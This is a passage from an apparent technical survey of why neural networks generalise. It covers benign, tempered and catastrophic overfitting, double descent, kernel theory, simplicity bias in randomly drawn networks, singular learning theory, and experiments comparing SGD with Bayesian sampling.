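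The condition requires many more unimportant directions than training examples, with a small total variance spread fairly evenly among those directions. In an infinite-dimensional space with fixed covariance, only a narrow range of eigenvalue decay rates meets it. For instance, if the covariance eigenvalues λ_k are proportional to 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1. The condition is much easier to meet when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

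*Deep learning* (Bartlett, 2021), a survey of the theory, describes the fitted function as the sum of a simple component that predicts and a spiky component that fits the noise but does little harm to predictions elsewhere. *Mind the spikes* (2023) shows both components in a small network. The network's activation function, which each unit applies to its input, adds small, rapid oscillations to an ordinary smooth function. After training, the smooth part of the network had learned the signal, and the oscillating part had fitted the noise and returned to zero between data points.

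Benign overfitting is fragile even with many weak directions. In the example, absorbing an error e on any training input adds e²/10 to the squared norm of the weights, which the solution keeps as small as possible. If the weak parts have different lengths, an error adds less on an input with a longer weak part, so the solution minimises a weighted sum of squared errors. This is harmless if some linear rule in the strong features is exactly right. Otherwise, the weighting shifts the solution away from the best linear rule. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, concludes that we should not generally expect benign overfitting in linear regression with squared error.

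Shamir also proves that benign overfitting on some regression problems rules it out on others. For example, the minimum-norm solution is the same under squared and absolute error, because it fits the training data perfectly either way. But the best prediction is the mean label under squared error and the median label under absolute error. If the noise is skewed, these differ, and a solution that approaches one cannot also approach the other.

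### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Theorems about benign overfitting usually let the input dimension grow with the number of examples. In practice, the dimension stays fixed as people collect more data, for example more images of the same size. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore fix the task, let the number of examples go to infinity and classify learners by the limit of their test error.

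| Type | Limit of the test error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest error any predictor can achieve | Networks stopped early in training; kernel regression with a suitable penalty |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible error, but better than guessing (in regression, finite) | Networks trained to interpolation; copying the nearest training example's label |
| Catastrophic | As bad as guessing (in regression, infinite) | Linear models with as many parameters as examples; regression with a Gaussian kernel |

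Copying the nearest neighbour's label is the easiest case to check. If 10% of the training labels are wrong at random, the nearest neighbour has a wrong label 10% of the time, so the noise does limited harm that more data doesn't remove.

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network, to interpolation on CIFAR10 images divided into animals and vehicles, with different shares of the training labels flipped. Test error rose with the share flipped, and the rise persisted as they added data, so the overfitting was tempered. On a two-class version of MNIST, an MLP trained for a single pass over the data behaved benignly, while the same architecture trained to interpolation was tempered. These experiments estimate an infinite-data limit from finite samples, but they don't support the idea that ordinary networks interpolate noise without increasing test error.

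*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the taxonomy in terms of information. Every interpolating model stores all the label noise in its training set. A benign model expresses none of that noise in its predictions on new inputs, and a tempered model expresses a fixed fraction. Even a catastrophic model's average prediction is wrong on a non-negligible share of inputs.

### Double descent

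As models grow, their test error can fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal observed this pattern in several linear and nonlinear models and named it double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues then found it in convolutional networks of increasing width trained on CIFAR10, most clearly when some training labels were wrong. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit all its training data.

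Two training examples show why. Suppose the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and both correct labels are 1. A linear model with two weights has exactly one perfect fit, (1, 0). If noise changes the second label to 1.1, the only perfect fit becomes (0, 1). The inputs are nearly parallel, so the weights must change a lot to give them slightly different outputs. On a new input, (1, −1), the model's prediction moves from 1 to −1.

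If we add a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the minimum-norm solution can use it to tell the examples apart, and the same noise changes the weights by only about (−0.005, 0.005, 0.1). Only one solution fits the training data at the threshold, but many fit beyond it, and gradient descent finds one with small weights.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), which appeared in a physics journal in 2026, derive the whole curve using random matrix theory. In their simplest case, all p features have variance 1 and the true rule depends on all of them, with a total signal variance of 1. For a minimum-norm solution without an explicit penalty, the expected squared distance from the true rule is

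- σ² · p/(m − p) if p < m;
- (1 − m/p) + σ² · m/(p − m) if p > m.

With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the formulas give:

| Features | Error |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 2.25 |
| 1,100 | 2.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The error peaks and then falls again, but no model with more than 1,000 features has a lower error than the one with 500. Overparameterisation does not help here because the signal is spread evenly over all the features, so the preference for minimum-norm solutions gives no advantage. Overparameterisation helps when a few strong directions carry most of the signal, as in the example of benign overfitting.

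Atanasov and colleagues explain the peak through ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. They show that the randomness of a finite sample acts, on average, like an increase in this penalty. Physicists call replacing a quantity with an effective one renormalisation. Without an explicit penalty, the effective penalty κ in the simple case is zero up to the threshold and p/m − 1 beyond it. At the threshold, nothing restrains the weights that fit the noise. Adding parameters beyond the threshold strengthens the effective penalty, which is how they explain the bias of overparameterised models toward simple interpolating solutions. Their simulations closely matched the formulas.

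They also find peaks in error without any label noise. If the features fall into groups of very different strength, the part of the signal the model cannot yet learn acts like noise, and error can peak each time the number of examples passes the number of features in a group.

Curth and colleagues (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that the horizontal axis of these plots is misleading. A minimum-norm solution is a weighted sum of the m training inputs, so it has at most m free coefficients even if the model has a million parameters. Beyond the threshold, adding parameters changes the features that training uses to set these coefficients but doesn't add more coefficients. They re-examine the early double-descent experiments on linear regression, decision trees and boosting, and find that each peak came where the experimenters switched to a different way of enlarging the model.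 When they plot test error against an effective number of parameters, based on how the model uses its training labels to predict on new inputs, the curves fold back into more traditional shapes.

The objection does not change the measured errors. It weakens the claim that double descent refutes the classical trade-off between fit and complexity, because the raw parameter count was a poor measure of complexity. Curth and colleagues did not re-examine deep networks in this way, but the compression bounds suggest that parameter counts are a poor measure there too.

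### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Linear regression would be a weak analogy for neural networks if there were no exact connection between them. One exists for very wide networks. A small change in the parameters θ changes a network's output f(x) approximately linearly:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ are the random starting parameters and ∇f lists the sensitivity of the output to each parameter. In a very wide network with suitable random starting parameters, so many parameters share the work that each barely has to move, and the approximation stays accurate throughout training. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the sensitivities at the start, and gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest change from θ₀.

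Such a model depends on the features only through the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their benign-overfitting theorem does not directly cover this case, because the theorem requires features built from independent components, which these are not.

The kernel determines the order of learning. Its eigenfunctions, or modes, φ₁, φ₂, … have eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. If the network's error has the shape of φ_k, training changes the output in that same shape, at a rate proportional to λ_k. The error in each mode therefore shrinks independently, as e^(−λ_k t) after training time t. At t = 5, the error in a mode with eigenvalue 1 has fallen to 0.7% of its starting value, while the error in a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 is still at 95%.

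For common architectures and evenly distributed inputs, the modes with large eigenvalues are smooth functions and those with small eigenvalues oscillate rapidly. Wide networks therefore learn the smooth components of the target first, a tendency called spectral bias. This derivation applies only in the kernel limit, so experiments are needed to show whether ordinary networks learn in the same order.

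### How well the task matches the kernel

The eigenvalues also determine what a kernel method can learn from a limited number of examples. Suppose that it interpolates m examples without an explicit penalty. On average, it learns the share

λ_k / (λ_k + κ)

of the target's component in mode k. The effective penalty κ takes whatever value makes these shares add up to m. Simon and colleagues describe this as a conservation law: with a fixed number of examples, a kernel can learn one mode better only by learning others worse. If there are M possible inputs, all equally likely, there are at most M modes, and the average share is m/M for every kernel that can fit any labels. This is a no-free-lunch result for kernel regression.

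Canatar and colleagues derived the resulting test error in 2021, and Atanasov and colleagues recover their formula. If v_k is the variance of the target's component in mode k, the expected squared error is

( Σ_k v_k · (κ/(λ_k + κ))² + γσ² ) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the sum of the squared shares divided by m. The formula combines the learner's bias, in λ_k, with the structure of the problem, in v_k.

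Consider a kernel with 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.0001. With 100 examples, κ is about 0.011, so the kernel learns 99% of each leading mode and 0.9% of each of the others. Without label noise, the error as a share of the target's variance is:

| Where the target's variance lies | Error |
|---|---|
| All in the 10 leading modes | 0.01% |
| 90% in the leading modes, 10% in the others | 11% |
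| All in the other 10,000 modes | 110% |

The learner and the amount of data are the same in each row. In the last row, the learner would do better if it ignored the data and predicted zero.

Canatar and colleagues measure this match, which they call task-model alignment, by the share of the target's variance in the first few modes. In MNIST, distinguishing zeros from ones has higher alignment with a neural tangent kernel than distinguishing eights from nines, and kernel regression learns it from fewer examples. When both the eigenvalues and the target's variance decline as powers of the mode number, m examples are enough to learn roughly the first m modes, and the error is roughly the variance in the remaining modes. Error therefore falls faster with more examples when the target is concentrated in the leading modes, up to a maximum rate set by the kernel.

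This formula is the most exact version available of the claim that networks generalise because their bias matches the task. It applies the same measure to the bias and the task, and it predicts failure as well as success. However, the measure depends on the architecture and the input distribution, and it is not Kolmogorov complexity. For example, parity has a short program, but it is among the modes with the smallest eigenvalues for typical kernels on bit strings. The formula also treats the kernel's features as Gaussian. Theorists can justify this in some high-dimensional settings, but the theory fails in some low-dimensional ones.

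Noise enters through the term γσ²/(1 − γ). Mallinar and colleagues calculate that when the eigenvalues fall as k^(−α), with α > 1, and there is no explicit penalty, noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the squared error however much data there is, so the overfitting is tempered. For networks with the ReLU activation max(z, 0), in the kernel limit, this added error shrinks roughly as 1/d, where d is the input dimension. Interpolation can therefore be nearly harmless in high dimensions, although the overfitting is still not benign.

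### Learning rules and exceptions together

English verbs mostly form the past tense by a rule, but a speaker also has to memorise exceptions, such as "went" for "go". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, solve a model in which a learner has to both learn a rule and memorise facts that don't follow it. Memorisation is part of the task in this model, whereas research on benign overfitting treats memorised labels as a source of error to limit.

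Farné and colleagues study a learner trained on random vectors with many independent coordinates. A fraction 1 − ε of the training labels follow a linear rule, and the rest are random "facts". The training data don't mark which labels are which. They measure the learner's error on new inputs labelled by the rule and its error in recalling the facts. A linear model cannot keep both errors low, because weights that follow the rule get about half of the facts wrong.

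Kernel methods can do both. In high dimensions, two random inputs are nearly perpendicular, with a similarity near 0, while each input has a similarity of 1 with itself. Only two properties of the kernel then matter:

- its slope at similarity 0, called μ₁², which carries information about the rule from one input to another;
- the extra value μ⋆² that it gives an input compared with itself, beyond what the slope accounts for.

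The extra value lets the model correct its output on one training example without affecting others, much as the weak features did in linear regression. It also acts as a hidden ridge penalty on the rule. For squared error, Farné and colleagues find that the ideal balance is

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are facts and 1.45 when 20% are. A kernel with this ratio recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel of this type can with squared error. If the ratio is lower, the best rule learning requires an explicit penalty, which makes the model forget some facts. If it is higher, the model recalls everything but learns the rule less well.

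When 10% of the training examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the ideal kernel misclassifies 20.8% of new inputs, and the best possible method 20.1%. The relative difference grows with more data. Quadrupling a large training set halves the kernel's error but would cut the lowest possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues derive the kernel's slower rate for squared error and conjecture it for another standard loss, the hinge loss. They leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

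### What fixed features leave out

All of these models have fixed features, so training chooses weights for them but cannot create new ones. Ordinary networks also change their hidden layers, which can matter a lot for some problems. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates and the target is the square of the input's component along one unknown direction. A kernel that treats all directions alike gives the same eigenvalue to all of the roughly 500,000 quadratic modes. By the conservation law, it needs at least 450,000 examples to learn 90% of the target, because it has to learn 90% of every other quadratic function too. Yet 1,000 numbers are enough to specify the direction. Unlike the fixed kernel, a network that can turn its hidden units toward that direction has a way to exploit this.

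Farné and colleagues tested the effect of learned features by training convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR10 images, with correct labels for cats and dogs and random labels for 1,228 automobiles. They then froze the hidden layers and refitted the final linear layer with ridge penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the model failed to reproduce many of the automobile labels at the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs. Training reduced this conflict in a two-layer network and removed it in a four-layer network, where the final layer that did best on new images also reproduced all 1,228 random labels. The experiment does not establish that depth was responsible, and the theory does not explain how training produced such features.

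Exact theories of feature learning exist for some small networks. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate how error falls with more data in shallow networks that learn their features with weight decay. They translate training into problems that statisticians had already solved, such as recovering a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. The bias towards solutions that use few features comes from weight decay in these networks, an explicit penalty that the networks in the random-label experiment did not need.

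## What untrained networks compute

The exact theory of bias in the kernel limit covers only very wide networks. For an ordinary network, we can estimate directly which functions it favours before it sees any data, by drawing all its parameters at random many times and recording which function it computes each time. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates P(f), the prior used in the marginal-likelihood bound. A plot of P(f) against complexity shows whether the probable functions are simple. Because the network is untrained, any bias must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random parameters.

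Each setting of a network's parameters produces a function, and Valle Pérez and colleagues call this mapping the parameter-function map. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions may have more settings than others. Training changes the parameters, but generalisation depends on the function they produce, so these differences could strongly affect which function training finds.

### Ten billion random networks

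In their main experiment, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. It has about 2,000 parameters and can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions in the counting example. They drew the parameters from Gaussian or uniform distributions, up to ten billion times, and recorded the network's output on all 128 possible inputs for each draw.

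If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in 10¹⁸. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

Under this formula, which has no adjustable constants, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws and the thousandth most common for about 0.001%. The choice of parameter distribution had very little effect on the curve.

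Valle Pérez and colleagues extend the formula to all 2¹²⁸ functions and estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude. But with ten billion draws they could not measure a probability below about 10⁻¹⁰, so they directly observed at most about eight orders of magnitude.

They then plotted probability against Lempel-Ziv complexity for 100 million draws. Every high-probability function had low complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. They left out functions that appeared only once, because such a function gets an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸ even if its true probability is 10⁻¹⁵.

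The same network also made more errors on unseen inputs when the target was more complex, and on random targets it did no better than guessing. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training data in this experiment, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a variant that trains more often on badly fitted examples.

Counting how often each labelling appears is impossible for larger problems, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to put two labels on 1,000 images and random networks would practically never repeat one. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore approximated the networks as infinitely wide. If an infinitely wide network has independent random parameters, its outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two inputs correlate. This distribution let them estimate the probability of a labelling without sampling networks until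 it appeared. They checked the approximation on ten MNIST images, which have only 1,024 possible labellings. Ten million random settings of the parameters in a network with two hidden layers of 784 units gave nearly the same frequencies as the Gaussian distribution.

They also drew 250 random four-layer convolutional networks, recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images, and estimated the probability of each labelling. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs with a nearby input that gets a different label. More probable labellings had lower ratios. This is weaker evidence than the seven-bit experiment because it rests on 250 labellings, approximate probabilities and a measure of local sensitivity rather than description length.

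Another calculation bears on whether real data suit this bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability that a random network gives the correct labels to 10,000 training images, divided into two groups of five classes. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they randomised more of the labels. Their error bounds for convolutional networks, 13.4% for MNIST and 48.5% for CIFAR10, allow a rough reconstruction of the probabilities for the true labels:

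| Labelling of 10,000 images | Approximate probability under a random network |
|---|---|
| True MNIST labels | 10⁻⁶²⁰ |
| True CIFAR10 labels | 10⁻²⁸⁸⁰ |
| Average over all possible labellings | 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ |

The true MNIST labels are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ times as probable as the average labelling. The advantage is much smaller for CIFAR10, where the network's error was also much higher (32%, compared with 2.3% for MNIST).

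### Why probable outputs must be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected the exponential pattern because of a general result about maps from inputs to outputs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive it by showing how to describe any output x of a known map:

1. Write a short program that runs the map on every possible input and lists how often each output occurs.
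2. Have the program give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for more frequent outputs. An output with probability P(x) needs about log₂(1/P(x)) bits, so an output with probability 1/1,024 needs about 10.
3. Supply the codeword for x. The program can then print x.

The program and codeword together describe x, so K(x) is at most log₂(1/P(x)) plus the length of the program. If the map has a short description, the program is short. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c), where the constant c does not depend on x.

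For practical use, Dingle and colleagues replace K with a computable estimate, such as one based on Lempel-Ziv complexity. For a network, the bound becomes

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where K(f) now stands for the estimate. The constant a converts units of estimated complexity into bits. It is roughly the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity among them. The constant b absorbs the remaining fixed terms, and its default value is zero. Researchers can also fit b to a small sample. In one of Dingle and colleagues' examples, a is 0.32, so an increase of 50 units in complexity lowers the maximum probability by a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000.

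The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be improbable. On a universal computer, which can run any program, the shortest program for x is one of the possible random inputs, so P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). This lower limit does not hold for less powerful maps. A perceptron, a network without hidden layers, cannot compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1, so that function has a probability of zero despite its very short program. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so such outputs have a limited share of the total probability.

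The derivation uses so little information about the map that the bound applies very widely. Dingle and colleagues list five conditions for the pattern to appear:

- the map has a short description compared with its typical outputs;
- it has many more inputs than outputs;
- it has many possible outputs;
- it is nonlinear;
- it does not mainly produce outputs that look random but have short programs, like the digits of π, because compression-based estimates would wrongly rate them as complex.

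The pattern appears in models of RNA folding, biological clocks, financial trading and plant growth. In the RNA model, half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) also reports the pattern in protein structures and finite-state machines.

One of Dingle and colleagues' examples shows why the first condition matters. They multiplied random strings of 32 bits by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s, then turned each number in the result into 0 or 1 according to its sign. Some outputs were far more probable than others, but the probable ones were not simpler. The matrix has 1,024 random entries, so the map is complex, and its details determine which outputs are common. When they built the matrix by repeatedly shifting a simple first row, the simplicity bias appeared.

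A neural network resembles this matrix map, but its weights are the map's random inputs, not part of the fixed map. A short program can compute the map, since it only has to put the weights into the architecture and evaluate the network on each of the network's own inputs.

The bound implies that any outputs much more probable than average must be simple. It holds even if every output is equally probable, so it does not establish that a map is biased. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes which systems show simplicity bias as an open question.

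### Single functions and typical draws

*A brief note on simplicity bias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that even if every simple function is more probable than every complex one, a random network might still usually compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. A bias among individual functions, which the post calls pointwise, therefore does not determine how complex the function a random network computes will typically be. Dingle and colleagues had made the same point about their bound.

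If the rank formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, each doubling of the rank adds the same share of the probability, 1/128, so the 2⁶⁴ most probable functions account for half of all random networks. If the ranking also roughly follows description length, about half of random networks compute functions that need more than 64 bits to describe. This preference for simple functions is weak in absolute terms, although almost no function chosen uniformly at random would have a description of 64 bits or less.

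Generalisation, however, depends on how the prior probability is divided among the functions that fit the training data. Under the same assumptions, a target that needs 20 bits has a prior probability of about 2⁻²⁷. If the learner sees 64 examples, a complex function unrelated to the target fits all of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so all such functions together keep about 2⁻⁶⁴ of the prior. The target alone has 2³⁷ times as much. The only other functions that could hold a significant share agree with the target almost everywhere. A pointwise bias can therefore be enough for good generalisation if the target is simple and the number of examples comfortably exceeds its description length. Like the marginal-likelihood bound, this calculation assumes that the learner chooses among the fitting functions in proportion to P(f).

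Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured the complexity of typical draws, using networks with up to eight hidden layers. Complex functions became more common as the number of hidden layers rose from zero to two, probably because the network could express more functions. With more than two layers, typical draws became simpler.

### Functions with unequal numbers of 0s and 1s

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that a bias exists for the perceptron. Their perceptron outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its n binary inputs is positive, and they ask how many of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations get the output 1.

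With two inputs, suppose the weights have sizes 2 and 1 and their signs are random:

| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Each choice of signs gives a different number of 1s. Mingard and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of inputs, n, and almost any weight sizes. So if all choices of signs are equally likely, every number of 1s from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2^(−n).

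For an untrained perceptron with seven inputs, each possible count of 1s in the output, from 0 to 127, has a probability of 1/128. Only one function never outputs 1, so it gets the whole 1/128. Seven perceptron functions output 1 exactly once, so each gets 1/896 on average. Many more functions output 1 about 64 times, and they share the same 1/128, so each gets far less on average. If we instead chose uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ functions, about 95% of the time we would get one that outputs 1 between 53 and 75 times, and the constant function would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸.

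A function has low entropy in this sense if its outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1. The theorem describes the whole distribution of draws, so the objection about pointwise bias does not apply. Unlike the coding argument, the theorem also proves that bias exists.

Mingard and colleagues prove that, with suitable thresholds, each additional layer in a very wide ReLU network further lowers the average entropy. In the limit of many layers, almost every random network computes a constant function. A constant function is as simple as possible, but its output doesn't depend on its input, so a stronger simplicity bias is not always more useful.

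The bias toward low entropy has exceptions. If the inputs are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold gives opposite outputs to opposite inputs, so exactly half of its outputs are 1. Adding hidden layers quickly restores the bias. With some other activation functions, such as tanh, P(f) looks uniform at certain settings.

Entropy is a crude measure of complexity. The string 010101… contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so its entropy is as high as possible, but its rule is only "return the last bit". Among perceptron functions with 64 ones, the seven most probable each return a single input bit, so the perceptron has a further bias that entropy does not capture. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found this bias in training, where a network given only targets with 64 ones made more errors on the more complex targets.

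### Why simple functions take up more parameter space

The coding bound implies that probable functions are simple, but it does not explain why many parameter settings produce the same simple function. One reason is that a simple function can leave many parameters unused. Suppose a network has 100 parameters with 16 possible values each. If a function fixes 10 parameters and leaves the other 90 free, a fraction 16⁻¹⁰ of all settings produce it, or about one in 10¹². If a function fixes 50, only about one in 10⁶⁰ do.

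Parameters become free in ordinary networks when part of the network has no effect. For example, if a ReLU unit's threshold is so high that it never activates, its outgoing weight can take any value and its incoming weights can vary widely without changing the function.

Mingard and colleagues make a similar argument for the perceptron. Each function is defined by a set of linear conditions on the weights, such as one weight exceeding the sum of two others. They find that complex functions typically need more conditions than simple ones, and each additional condition tends to leave a smaller region of parameter space. They conjecture that functions with more conditions are therefore less probable.

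Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, provides a measure of this redundancy called the learning coefficient, λ. Consider a network with one hidden unit and two parameters:

f(x) = w₁ · tanh(w₂x).

The network computes f(x) = 0 whenever w₁ or w₂ is zero, so the solutions form two lines in the plane of parameters. It computes f(x) = tanh(x) only when both parameters are 1 or both are −1, so there are just two solutions.

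If we allow a small squared error ε, both parameters must stay within about √ε of a solution for tanh(x), so the region that works has an area proportional to √ε · √ε = ε. Near the two lines that give the zero function, only one parameter has to be that close to zero, so the area shrinks roughly as √ε. The learning coefficient is the exponent of ε, which is 1 for tanh(x) and ½ for the zero function. If we reduce ε by a factor of 100, the area for tanh(x) shrinks by a factor of 100, but the area for the zero function shrinks by a factor of only about 10.

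Watanabe's theory uses λ to describe a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings according to how well they fit. Among regions that fit equally well, each region's share of this belief is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a region whose λ is lower by ½ gets about 100 times as large a share.

In models where the redundancy takes a simple form, 2λ equals the effective number of parameters, and each irrelevant parameter lowers λ by ½. Daniel Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus short*, warns against concluding from this that λ can be treated as a description length for neural networks, where it depends on the data distribution as well as the function.

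Murfet's example is a computer that reads each symbol of its program with a small probability of error, e. λ is lower if misreading some of the symbols never affects the output, and to this extent λ favours short programs. But λ is also lower for programs that can correct errors. The squared error grows as e² if one misreading can change the output, but only as e⁴ if it takes two, so it stays small over a wider range of e. λ can therefore be lower for a program that corrects errors than for a shorter one that does not.

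Murfet concluded in 2024 that nobody should assume a fundamental connection between this kind of simplicity and description length in neural networks. He has since contributed to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which studies that connection using the theory of minimum description length. That theory measures code length relative to a chosen class of models, so it does not equate λ with Kolmogorov complexity.

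The link between redundancy and program length is therefore reliable in only one direction. A function that takes up a large share of parameter space has a short description, by the coding argument. But a function with a short program may still take up very little space, because the architecture may need many precisely set parameters to compute it.

### How the bias depends on the architecture

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested whether simplicity bias is a general property of neural networks. They drew random weights for MLPs with two inputs, evaluated each network on a regular grid, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. One of their measures of complexity was the average frequency of the waves that make up the image, weighted by each wave's strength. This average is higher for images with fine detail than for smooth ones. They also measured compressibility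 and the order of the polynomials needed to approximate the function, and all these measures correlated closely.

The results depended on the components:

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low complexity at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU activations (smoother relatives of ReLU) | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth or weight size |
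| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Complexity rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower complexity |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Gating, which multiplies signals by one another | Higher complexity, even with ReLU |
| More units per layer | No effect |

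ReLU and tanh networks differ because their units respond differently to larger inputs. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by ten multiplies its output by ten, but the shape of the function stays the same. A tanh unit levels off at −1 and 1, so larger inputs turn its gentle slope into a steep step, and several layers of these steps produce detailed patterns. Many of the weight sizes tested were larger than practitioners normally use at the start of training, although Teney and colleagues point out that large signals inside a trained network would have the same effect.

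Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its hidden units compute sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its adjustable parameters set the strength and position of each wave. With random parameters, its outputs look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

Teney and colleagues conclude that architectures can have a bias toward any level of complexity. This is compatible with the coding bound, which rules out a high probability for any single complex function. Teney and colleagues measure the complexity of typical draws, and most draws can be complex if the network spreads its probability over a huge number of complex functions. A tanh network with large weights therefore doesn't violate the bound.

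The findings of Teney and colleagues rule out the general claim that neural networks favour simple functions just because they are neural networks. They suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers kept the architectures that worked well on real data. If so, the bias of networks matches the structure of data partly because people selected for it, but this explanation also requires real data to contain simple patterns.

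Teney and colleagues extended the test to the transformer, the architecture of most large language models. They gave GPT-2 random weights and one random token (a word or part of a word), then had it generate 100 more tokens by always taking the most probable one. They repeated this 1,000 times with new weights. The sequences were relatively compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues had already observed. Replacing the usual GELU activation with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex, much as in the MLPs. This suggests that transformers get their bias from the same components as MLPs. However, we can learn much less about a network's function from one sequence than from the complete list of outputs in the seven-bit experiment. Teney and colleagues also could not explain some irregularities in how complexity changed with the size of the signals.

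### From random draws to trained networks

Randomly drawn networks almost never fit a realistic training set. The probability that one labels 10,000 MNIST images correctly is 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is too low for sampling to find one in practice. Researchers can therefore estimate the probabilities of functions that fit the training data by direct counting only in very small problems. For larger problems, they have to approximate these probabilities in other ways.

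Training may easily reach a function that is practically impossible to draw at random. Teney and colleagues note that ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which gradient descent can find. The random-label experiment shows this on a large scale, since SGD fitted labellings that a random network would essentially never produce. Experiments on the optimiser are needed to test whether training finds functions that fit the data with probability proportional to P(f).

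It is also unclear which parameter distribution represents a trained network. When Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the weights after SGD, the variance was about a tenth of the value they had used for their error bounds. With the measured variance, the bounds rose above 50% at every level of label corruption, which makes them useless for a task with two classes. They suggest that SGD may have a stronger or better bias than random sampling predicts. They add that the variance of trained weights may not be the right one for the prior, because it also depends on where the solutions lie in parameter space.

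## Experiments that change the optimiser or the strength of the bias

Good generalisation could come from the architecture's bias, the optimiser or both. An ordinary trained network has both, so its performance alone does not show which is responsible. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by finding solutions without SGD, and by weakening the architecture's bias while keeping the training method fixed.

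### Comparing SGD with random sampling

The marginal-likelihood bound assumes a learner that picks among the functions that fit the training set S in proportion to P(f). This distribution is the Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S). If SGD finds each function with a probability close to P_B(f|S), it adds little to the architecture's existing bias.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for a network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and about 1.9 million parameters. They trained it from a million random starts on 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped each run as soon as the network fitted every training image. They identified the resulting function by its labels for 100 test images, which distinguish 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They drew a million samples of the posterior from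 the infinite-width approximation.

The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Bayesian samples 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. For both methods, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. Results were similar with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on images of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

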